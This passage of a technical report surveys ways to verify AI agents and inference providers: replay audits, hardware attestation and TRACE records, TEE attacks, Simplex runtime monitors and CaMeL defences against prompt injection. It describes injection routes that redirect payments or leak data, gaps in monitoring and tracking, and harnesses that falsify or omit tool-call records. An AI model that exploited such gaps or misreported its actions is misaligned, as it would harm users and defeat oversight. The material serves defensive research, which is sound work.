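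In November 2025, researchers tested Token-DiFR on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the highest-scoring token and no seed is needed. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with what they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence.

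### How many answers to replay

Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, and a checker doesn't have to replay all of it. Suppose an auditor replays a random 1% of answers and always recognises a substituted one. If the provider cheats on a share s of its answers, the chance that n answers go by without detection is

(1 − 0.01·s)ⁿ

| Share of answers substituted | Answers before an even chance of detection | Answers before a 95% chance |
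|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

An insulin pump that makes a decision every five minutes would take about ten days to produce 2,995 answers, but an auditor who samples from 10,000 such pumps would have that many in 90 seconds. Cheating less often only delays detection, because the limit is still about 300 substituted answers, as it was with random requests for proofs.

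The auditor won't always recognise a substituted answer, especially a short one. After ten tokens, the strict AUC for the 4-bit Qwen model was only 0.55. The auditor can pool many short answers, but if most of them are honest, they dilute the evidence. If the auditor recognises only one substituted answer in five, the numbers in the table become about five times larger.

Replaying 10,000 out of a million honest answers would produce about 100 false alarms if the threshold flags 1% of honest replays. A single failure is therefore not enough to accuse a provider, but it is a reason to replay more of its answers.

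Anchuri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to spot checks. The provider commits to a trace of the computation, then reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through it, which cuts the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. One check may miss a substitution, but the chance of detection grows if the provider keeps cheating.

As with those requests, the auditor must choose which answers to check only after the provider has given them. Tests at temperature zero are weak here if customers normally use a higher setting, because the provider can tell which requests are tests.

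### Who can run the check

Replay requires the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can replay answers from an open-weight model, but only the owner, or an auditor the owner trusts with the weights, can replay answers from a closed one. As with Sable, the auditor also sees the prompts. Other customers of a closed model would need a cryptographic proof or an attestation from the provider's hardware.

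Pal and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Ritual, propose a way for customers to check an open-weight model they can't run themselves. The customer hides a few test tokens in an encrypted prompt, so the provider can't tell which tokens are the test, and compares the model's raw scores for them with a table that a trusted party computed in advance. Cheating can be distinguished from rounding because it changes the raw scores far more. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, rounding changed them by at most 10.9 in total, while even one extra training step changed them by at least 471. But running a model on encrypted prompts is still much slower than running it normally.

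A match on activations shows only that the model could have processed the text. A provider could write "continue insulin" itself, feed the sentence through the approved model and send genuine activations. Token-DiFR prevents this as long as the provider doesn't choose the seed, a condition Sable also has to meet. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one draft the tokens.

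A valid cryptographic proof makes it practically impossible to pass off a wrong computation, even for a single token, and the verifier doesn't need the weights. Replay gives only statistical evidence and requires a trusted checker that has the weights, but it adds almost nothing to the provider's costs.

Like a proof that arrives too late, replay can't prevent a bad action. If an auditor finds on Monday that a cheaper model has been setting insulin doses since Friday, patients have already received those doses all weekend.

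## Hardware-backed records of agent runs under TRACE

Proofs and replays check what the model computed, but an agent that pays invoices also depends on the code that reads the invoices, the harness and the file of spending rules. Someone could change any of these and still get a valid proof for every answer the model gives. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run all of this software, and its processor can sign a statement of what it loaded. TRACE, an open specification that the Linux Foundation took over in August 2026, uses these statements to produce signed records of agents' runs.

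### From a random challenge to a decision

*Remote attestation* checks over a network what software another machine is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It defines three roles for remote attestation. The *attester* supplies evidence about itself, the *verifier* checks that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one example, a bank system refuses to transact with a machine unless attestation shows that the machine is in a good state.

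Suppose a clinic's agent is about to send an instruction to a payment gateway, the service that executes payments. The agent's machine is the attester, and the gateway is the relying party.

1. The verifier sends the agent's machine a fresh random number.
2. Software in the agent's TEE creates a pair of keys for its connection to the gateway. It gives the processor the random number and a hash of the public key.
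3. The processor puts both into a report. It adds a *measurement*, which is a hash of the software it loaded at the start, along with its firmware version and whether debugging is switched off. It signs the report with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier traces the signature to the chip maker's certificate and checks the random number. It then compares the measurement with the hash of the approved software, and rejects firmware with known flaws.
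5. The verifier signs a result and sends it to the gateway.
6. The gateway checks that the result is recent and that the agent is using the key named in the report. It then applies its own rules and decides whether to accept the instruction.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but only if the verifier checks it. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) tested Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, with evidence from an emulated security chip. The verifier rejected a report with a changed measurement and another with one altered byte. But its code for this kind of evidence never compared the random number in the report with the one for the session, so a correctly signed old report could have passed.

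AMD, Intel and Arm processors support remote attestation through SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA, respectively. Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs support it too. Since large models usually run on GPUs, the verifier often needs a report from the processor and one from each GPU. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the GPU's random number from the same inputs as the processor's, so that nobody can pair a processor's report with one from another machine's GPU. If one of eight GPUs fails the check, the whole machine fails.

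The relying party also has to decide whose signatures to accept. It can check reports against the chip maker's published certificates and trust nobody else. Or it can use a checking service run by the cloud provider or the chip maker, but then it has to trust that company to run it properly. A clinic that chose its cloud provider may accept this. For end users, who usually had no say in the choice, Spina and colleagues suggest accepting only the chip maker's certificates by default. Under that rule, GPU evidence that arrives through Nvidia's checking service would not count.

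### Why a check at start-up is not enough

Most attestation today checks a machine once, usually when it starts. An agent that passes could load malicious code five minutes later, and its original report would still have a valid signature.

Spina and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, worked with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, to propose a framework designed for ongoing checks. It is a draft for public review, and an open-source reference implementation is still planned as future work. The framework divides the evidence into three layers.

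The *platform* layer covers the chip and its firmware, and either passes or fails.

The *image* layer covers the software loaded into the TEE, which must match a list of approved hashes. The platform's vendor sets the hashes for the operating system and the monitoring tools, and customers can't override them, so an insider at the clinic with valid credentials can't approve a doctored operating system. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes and would take too long to hash at every start, so the operator stores them in an encrypted form that lets the TEE detect any change when it decrypts them. This layer also covers the files that hold an agent's system prompt and safety filters.

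The *runtime* layer covers what happens after startup. By default, monitoring software checks every 60 seconds that important structures in the operating system's core have not changed. It also checks whether the programs that have started, and the network connections they have opened, match what the operator expects. Unusual behaviour can raise an alert without failing the machine, which gives operators time to refine the rules.

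Runtime checks have known gaps. Agents are often written in languages such as Python, which can load new code while a program is running, and the hash checks may miss that code. An attacker can also hide stolen data in traffic to a permitted address. Even perfect checks would still run a minute apart, so an agent that sends one payment a second could send 60 between checks.

The program that compares the evidence with the approved values runs inside the TEE or next to it. This keeps private data from leaving, but outsiders see only the verdict. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that someone who tampered with this program's settings could make it sign false passes, and they recommend including a hash of the settings in the evidence.

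Another program, the *publisher*, sends the verdicts to the organisations that rely on them. If an attacker controlled the publisher, it could hide a failure or resend an old pass. The framework has three defences:

- The publisher can't forge evidence, because it doesn't have the TEE's signing keys. Each message also has a number that only goes up, so the recipient can reject old ones.
- The recipient treats silence as failure. Spina and colleagues recommend waiting for two reporting intervals, which is two minutes at the default setting.
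- The verdicts also go into a public append-only log, so anyone can compare the log with what the publisher sent.

Spina and colleagues write that any discrepancy with the log would prove irrefutably that the publisher lied. But if verdicts reach the log only through the publisher, the publisher can withhold a failure from both the log and what it publishes, leaving no discrepancy to find.

A verdict has more effect if the agent can't work without it. Spina and colleagues recommend that a separate service hold the cryptographic keys the agent needs to read its data, and release them only after attestation passes. If a later check fails, the service revokes the keys, and the operator replaces the machine instead of repairing it. The new machine has to pass every check before it gets any keys.

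Revoking a key doesn't erase data the agent has already decrypted, and the agent may still hold credentials for other services. Spina and colleagues therefore suggest that these credentials expire within two or three reporting intervals, which is up to three minutes at the default setting.

### Load balancers and the link to the TEE

In the exchange above, the gateway checked that the agent was using the key named in the report. A client that sends private data to an AI service in a TEE needs to make the same check. Without it, an attacker could carry out a *relay attack*, forwarding a genuine report from a TEE while reading the client's data on a different machine.

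The usual defence is to put a hash of the TEE's public key into the report, so the client can compare it with the key that secures its connection. This works only if the encrypted connection runs all the way to the TEE, and in many services it doesn't. A *load balancer*, which spreads requests over many machines, often decrypts each request, uses its contents to choose a machine, and opens a new encrypted connection to that machine. The client then sees the load balancer's key, which doesn't match the report. Web firewalls and content delivery networks can cause the same problem. Spina and colleagues write that the problem affects most real deployments.

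They describe three ways around it:

- The operator can use a simpler load balancer that forwards the encrypted traffic without opening it. It can no longer route requests by their content, but many AI services don't need that.
- The client and the TEE can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. Some services do this already, but there is no standard for it yet.
- The operator can attest the load balancer itself. The client then has to trust that the load balancer works correctly, which is a weaker guarantee.

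### Risks that remain

Spina and colleagues list five risks that their framework does not remove:

- The owner of the host machine can switch the agent off or cut its connection. A TEE protects secrecy and integrity, but it can't keep a service running.
- New *side-channel* attacks, which infer secrets from such things as timing, may work until the chip maker fixes them.
- The approved software may contain bugs. The framework may detect the consequences of an attack, but it doesn't prevent the bug.
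- An attacker may change data without changing code. Their example is a value in memory that marks a user as an administrator.
- An attacker with physical access may tamper with the chip. The framework leaves this to the cloud provider's physical security.

Attacks on data matter a lot for AI agents. If an attacker replaces the supplier's account number in the agent's memory, the unchanged, approved program pays the wrong account, and all three layers can still pass. Hidden instructions in an invoice could have the same effect by causing the model to change the account. Spina and colleagues put this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, outside the scope of attestation too.

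Three studies in the autumn of 2025 showed that physical attacks can be cheap. With WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University broke Intel's older SGX technology by extracting an attestation key from a server, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham needed only brief physical access and about $50 of equipment to read and change data that SGX was protecting, and to make a tampered virtual machine pass AMD's attestation. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

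TEE.fail, from the Georgia Tech and Purdue group, extended the problem to newer servers with DDR5 memory, again for less than $1,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and secret keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD. They also used the Intel keys to undermine Nvidia's attestation, so AI workloads could appear to run in a protected environment when they didn't. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

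Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said physical security measures reduce the risk.

In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany published StackWarp, an attack that lets someone who controls the host machine interfere with programs inside an AMD-protected virtual machine. It needs no physical access. AMD rated the underlying flaw as low severity and released updates that fix it.

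If a cloud company guards its data centre well, its customers may reasonably accept the risk of physical tampering. That risk is harder to accept when the operator being checked owns the server, because the operator can open the machine at any time. A stolen attestation key can also make an ordinary computer elsewhere look like a genuine TEE. A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only chips on a list of machines in known data centres, but then it has to trust whoever keeps the list.

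### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE stands for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. It defines a common format for records, so that a customer can check agents on different clouds and different chips in the same way. The published example in *TRACE* describes a payments agent:

| Field | What the example contains | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The agent's identity | An identity service |
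| model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Software in the TEE |
| runtime | The type of TEE and the measurement | The processor |
| policy | A hash of the rules and whether the system enforces them | Software in the TEE |
| data_class | The label "confidential" | The operator |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the record of tool calls, and their number | Software in the TEE |
| build_provenance | Which service built the software | The build service |
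| appraisal | The verdict and the verifier's address | The verifier |
| transparency | The record's address in a public log | The log |
| cnf | A public key | Software in the TEE |

The record also includes a creation time, which in the example corresponds to 23 June 2025, a year before the date in the record's log address. This is presumably a mistake, but software that relies on such records should check for conflicts like this.

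The processor's report contains very little about what the agent did. It covers the firmware, a measurement of the software and a short field that the software can fill in. If the software puts a hash of its public key in that field and signs the rest of the record with the matching private key, an outsider can tell that the measured software produced the record. The software writes the entries about tool calls itself, and the processor does not check them.

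This is better than an ordinary log because a verifier could reject a harness modified to falsify its records, like the one in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The modified harness would have a different measurement. But attestation would not reveal tool calls that the approved program itself leaves out of its records, as SWE-agent did.

The model field has a different weakness. The example names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights, but Anthropic does not publish those weights. If the clinic's agent uses the model through an API, its TEE can record the model name the service returned. Only Anthropic, or a company that hosts the model for it, could attest that the weights match the hash.

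The public log is a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To check that an entry is in the log, an outsider needs only the hashes along one path through the tree, about 20 for a log of a million records. If the operator later changes a record, the record no longer matches its entry in the log. The log can still be missing records, so a customer who expects one for every payment has to count the payments independently.

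Version 0.1, published in June 2026, was a developer preview whose format could still change. It supported Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100, and the project planned to add GPUs from other makers. A companion program checks an agent's tool calls against the operator's rules as they pass through it, so a call that bypasses it would not appear in the record.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that TRACE was developed by OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing products that process data inside TEEs, with Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and AMD and Intel, which sell the processors TRACE needs. The foundation now provides neutral governance, so that no single vendor decides what counts as evidence. Early statements also said that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation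 Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* notes that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

There is little evidence that anyone relies on TRACE in production yet. The Linux Foundation reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads include tests and automatic installations, and its announcement named no organisation that uses TRACE for real work. A TRACE record can show which software reported an action, but proving what happened outside the TEE requires other evidence. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore claimed too much about proof in saying of agents that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine.

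### Two IETF drafts

Two proposals at the IETF deal with the part of the record that describes the agent's behaviour. Neither is a standard, and anyone can submit a draft.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording a whole agent conversation, so that an investigator could read records from different vendors with the same software. The format has separate entries for user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool results, the model's written reasoning and system events. The record is signed, and each entry can point to the one it follows from. The February draft was due to expire on 29 August 2026 unless renewed.

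Its first goal is to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place, which a signature alone can't do. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the reasoning a model writes down may differ from the reasoning that led to its action.

Sokolov proposes a smaller record for a single action. It contains hashes of the authority for the action, the exact instruction and the outcome, plus a reference to an attestation of the machine. Sokolov states that this record does not make an agent's report an independently observed fact.

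The record and the attestation must be linked in both directions. If only the record refers to the attestation, someone with the record's signing key could replace "payment failed" with "payment sent" and keep the same reference. If the signed attestation also contains a hash of the outcome, the new outcome won't match that hash. Sokolov showed this with an emulated security chip, but hasn't built the complete system.

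The two formats could work together. A conversation record can show how an agent came to propose a payment, and the action record can include a hash of that conversation record. The gateway needs only the action record, so the clinic doesn't have to send it the whole conversation. The hashes in the action record should also cover a random number, as commitments do, so that nobody can work out the supplier and amount by guessing.

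### Who can attest what in one payment

In Sokolov's main example, a person approves a *mandate* that lets an agent pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. Suppose the clinic has a €5,000 mandate for its glucose sensor supplier, but its finance manager also has to approve each payment.

The agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay €4,800. The manager's phone shows the amount and the account number, and she signs exactly that instruction with a key on her phone. The gateway checks the mandate and her signature, sends the money and signs a receipt. No single participant can vouch for the whole payment:

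| Fact | Who can attest it |
|---|---|
| The agent's machine had loaded the approved software in a genuine TEE | The processor in that machine |
| The agent was using these spending rules and proposed this payment | Software in the TEE, which the processor has measured |
| A particular model, hosted elsewhere, wrote the proposal | The company that hosts the model |
| The manager approved this amount and this account | The manager, with a key that the agent can't use |
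| The gateway executed the instruction, and did so only once | The gateway |
| The money reached the supplier | The supplier or its bank |

The manager's separate key is important because if she only clicked "approve" in the agent's own window, the evidence of her approval would be a line in the agent's record, which a faulty agent could write without her.

Suppose an attacker changes the account number in the agent's memory after the approver has signed the payment. The processor's report stays the same because the code hasn't changed. The signature covers the original account number, so the gateway can still catch the change, but only if it checks the signature against the instruction it is about to execute rather than an earlier copy from the agent.

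If the attacker changes the account number on the invoice before the agent reads it, the approver's signature gives no protection. She sees the wrong number and may approve it without noticing. Every signature would then be valid, and all the records would agree. The clinic could catch the change by comparing the number with the one it has on file, or by calling the supplier.

A stolen attestation key would do more damage if the gateway required only the mandate. An attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as the clinic's agent, and the service that releases keys after a successful check might then release the agent's keys to the attacker. The attacker could use them to send instructions that the gateway accepts, although the mandate would still limit those instructions to one supplier and €5,000. If the gateway also requires the manager's signature, the attacker can't send a payment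 unless she approves it.

Records can also disagree without an attack. For example, the gateway may send the money, but its reply may get lost. The agent then wrongly records the payment as failed, in a record with a valid attestation, and tries again. If both attempts have the same payment number, the gateway can recognise the repeat and return the original receipt instead of paying the supplier twice.

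## Checking a command before it takes effect

A signed record can show that a clinic's agent paid the wrong account, but only after the money has gone. In *runtime assurance*, a small, trusted checker examines each command before it takes effect and can override the complex controller that issued it. To confirm that the rules permitted a command, an outsider has to verify the checker and make sure that no command can bypass it, but doesn't have to verify the controller, which may be a large neural network. Someone still has to specify in advance what the checker should prevent.

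### The Simplex design

The best-known version is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. It has three parts:

- The *complex controller* performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
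- The *simple controller* performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- The *monitor* decides when the simple controller has to take over.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, the system falls back on bubble sort, a slow method that is easy to prove correct. The final list is therefore correct even if the fast program has bugs.

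A moving car can't redo a bad decision like this, so its monitor has to step in while the simple controller can still prevent the harm. A state is *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor works out what state each proposed command would lead to, and lets the command through only if that state is recoverable. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once, while the system's current state is still recoverable.

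Sha's article is also relevant to designs in which several programs vote. Foo's slide deck *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises the article's argument that splitting a budget among several versions can make a system more or less reliable, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than variety.

Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its simple backup controller. Engineers disagree about how much of such a system to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools. One wants the monitor and the backup fully verified before use. The other lets the system compute safe paths as it runs and return to the latest one if necessary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) used the second approach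 to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it during operation. One of its test cases was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically.

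### A braking example

A car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A neural network plans its route, and its simple controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The car needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

to stop, where v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the braking. The monitor must intervene before the gap falls below that.

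In practice it has to intervene slightly earlier. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. A gap of 27 metres would shrink to 25.5 by the next check, when intervening would be too late, so the limit rises to 27.75 metres. If the car could also accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the limit rises to about 28.7 metres.

Suppose the sensor reads 5 metres too long. When the measured gap is 26.25 metres, the real one is 21.25. The car uses up 7.5 metres before the brakes respond, which leaves 13.75 for braking, and it hits the obstacle at

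√(15² − 2 × 6 × 13.75) = √60 ≈ 7.7 m/s

or about 28 km/h. As with the faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight, every component after the sensor worked as designed. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 metres, they can add 5 metres to the limit. That doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore extends the design to perception, so that a learned system isn't the only thing looking for obstacles.

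Stopping distance also depends on the road. If a wet surface halves the car's deceleration to 3 m/s², the car needs 45 metres to stop. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would often brake unnecessarily on a dry one. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. During operation, their system determines which states the backup can recover from under current conditions, and it can choose among several backups, which leaves the complex controller more freedom.

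Insulin keeps acting for hours after a pump delivers it, so a monitor that waits for low glucose may stop the pump too late. The monitor has to account for the insulin already in the body.

### Protecting the checker from attack

A monitor is useless if an attacker can rewrite its limits. The complex controller is often the easiest part to attack because it takes in so much outside data. It may also share a computer with the monitor. HACMS, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, developed ways to isolate a vehicle's critical software from the rest of its software.

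One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2013 a *red team*, professional hackers whom DARPA had hired to attack the helicopter, gained enough control over the original version to crash it or send it anywhere.

Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which passes commands from the ground to the flight computer, around seL4. This is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* what they have proved about its 10,000 lines of code:

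- The code behaves only as its formal specification predicts.
- A program can't change another program's data, or gain more access, unless the access rules allow it.
- A program can't read another program's data without permission. This proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the existing software onto seL4 inside a *virtual machine*, which behaves like a separate computer. They then split the software into isolated parts and rewrote the critical ones, but left the camera software on ordinary Linux. They designed the system so that only authenticated commands could reach the flight computer.

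The red team had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that the team then got full control of the part running the camera. They also had all the code and documentation, but they couldn't break out of that part. In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight. The attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe flight, and the two pilots on board noticed no difference.

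DARPA's claim that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's part of the system is a little too strong. Fisher reports in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers proved some properties of the whole system, including protection against unauthenticated messages. But seL4's developers describe the link between their proofs and the security analysis of the whole system as informal. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly.

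Isolation doesn't ensure that a command is sensible, either. A genuine order from the ground to fly into a hill would pass the authentication check. The helicopter can also use its camera to find a position on the ground and circle it, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), and a compromised camera could send false data. The mission software checks the camera's data before using it, but such a check may miss plausible false data.

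### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force has relied on runtime limits while testing neural networks in the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose computers can imitate other aircraft or hand control to an experimental program. The Air Current reports that the jet's "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Force left them unchanged when it upgraded the jet to run machine-learning models. A safety pilot on board can also switch off the test software, and Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* describes the aircraft's own unmodified safety systems as a final safeguard.

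Early flights with AI agents revealed no major problems, but a DARPA programme manager said in iConnect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* that they differed in some ways from the simulations. Later the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says the tests began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI.

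That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic limits stepped in. It also isn't clear how much a pilot could have done during the closest passes. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

In the latest reported tests, a Lockheed Martin AI evaded missiles, according to *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, an undated article on Bolt Flight, a small aviation site. The same limits can keep the aircraft within its safe range while the AI tries an evasive turn, but they can't show whether the turn was a good one.

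### Tagged data in CaMeL

A checker can examine a software agent's tool calls before they run. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It tags every value with its source and checks each call against a policy before it runs. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent into two language models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A *quarantined* model that can't use tools reads the outside data, so the *privileged* model that plans the task never sees it.

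Suppose a clinic's finance manager tells the agent to pay the invoice that the sensor supplier emailed today, then email the supplier a confirmation. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program:

```
email = latest_email(sender=supplier)
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
send_money(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
send_email(supplier, "We have paid your invoice.")
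```

CaMeL runs the program one step at a time:

1. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns €4,800 and an account number. Both values inherit the tag.
3. Before `send_money` runs, CaMeL checks the clinic's policy. An untrusted account number is acceptable only if it is on the clinic's list of known suppliers. Otherwise the manager has to approve it.
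4. Before `send_email` runs, CaMeL checks the recipient. The address comes from the clinic's own address book, so the email goes out.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the patient list, the list is not forwarded, because the program has no step that does so. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. That would not change the program, and step 3 would stop the payment.

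AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, cite CaMeL's published result that an agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Two attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain that in one of them the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker. In the other, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document.

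Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program sets a variable to "the balance is high" and changes it only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. The second leak is in the code that restarts a failed program. This code runs outside the tracking, so an attacker can learn a secret one bit at a time from whether each attempt fails.

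### What later systems add

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other, even if each runs CaMeL. In the paper's example, one agent reads job applications from a database and another sends a summary over Slack. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its instructions to the second agent, which treats everything it receives as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database therefore made the second agent email the applicants' data to an outsider.

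The fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separate CaMeL agents, and never with the fix. On a different benchmark, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the fix lowered it by another 3.2. The drop was smaller for the two strongest models.

A CaMeL policy also checks each call separately, so one that allows payments of up to €5,000 might not stop the agent from making ten of them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about whole runs, written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. These rules can also require that something eventually happens, such as a confirmation after every payment.

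All these systems depend on what their rules cover. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. In its tests, attackers could still divert payments to other known payees. In one run, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the policy didn't forbid this.

Singh and Srinivasa studied a similar gap. Their agent had permission to send status reports to an approved service, and an attacker got it to send a secret to the same service. They tried blocking any message that contained a complete line from a secret file, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a small follow-up test, a rule that accepted only one exact report blocked both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting until they changed it to ignore those differences.

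### The cost of false interventions

When a checker blocks a harmless command, a user's task goes undone or a car brakes in traffic for no reason. Suppose a car's monitor prevents one collision every 10,000 hours but brakes needlessly once every 100 hours. It then brakes needlessly 100 times for each collision it prevents. If needless braking causes a rear-end collision one time in 200, the monitor causes one collision for every two it prevents.

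Two sets of tests on AgentDojo compare similar agents with and without policy checks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. *SPA* (2026) tested another system that plans first and then tracks where data goes.

| System | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
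| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
| SPA | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

In all three cases the checks stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. Planning before reading any outside data had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The checks may still be worth having for a bank, since a single changed account number can be expensive and real attackers, unlike a fixed benchmark, would adapt to the defence.

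To reduce this drawback, Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that can approve particular uses of untrusted data, but only while writing its plan, before it reads any of that data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks occurred in a task that asks the agent to pay as a file instructs. If the agent can't approve the use of the file's contents, it blocks the attack but can't complete the task.

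*APPA* (2026) helps the agent find a permitted way to continue after a block. None of the 720 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64% to 77% of its tasks. *Sightline* (2026) removes tags from values that untrusted data didn't actually influence, so fewer harmless calls trigger the policy. In a small replay of earlier runs, a strict policy using its tags still blocked all 34 calls that carried out attacks.

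A system can also send uncertain cases to a person for approval. But Willison warns that people who must approve too many actions start approving everything. People may review payments more carefully if a policy requires approval only for new suppliers rather than for every invoice.

### Decisions without a rule to check

The car's monitor works because engineers can define the harm as a distance, the car can measure that distance in time to act, and it can fall back on braking. Many medical and legal decisions have no comparable definition of harm, no way to measure it in time, and no equivalent fallback.

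Suppose an agent reads a scan and reports no sign of cancer. A checker can confirm that the scan belongs to the right patient and that the report covers every image. But no simple rule can detect a missed tumour. If one could, the clinic would not need the agent. The harm from a miss may take months to appear. There is also no safe default, because an untreated tumour keeps growing and sending every patient for a biopsy would injure some healthy people.

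Software can check a prescription against the patient's allergies, other medicines and the maximum dose. These checks prevent some serious errors, but a prescription can pass them all and still be for the wrong disease.

The same problem arises when a legal agent advises a client to accept a settlement. A checker can confirm that the cited cases exist and the deadline hasn't passed, but not that the offer is fair. The client may never find out what a court would have awarded.

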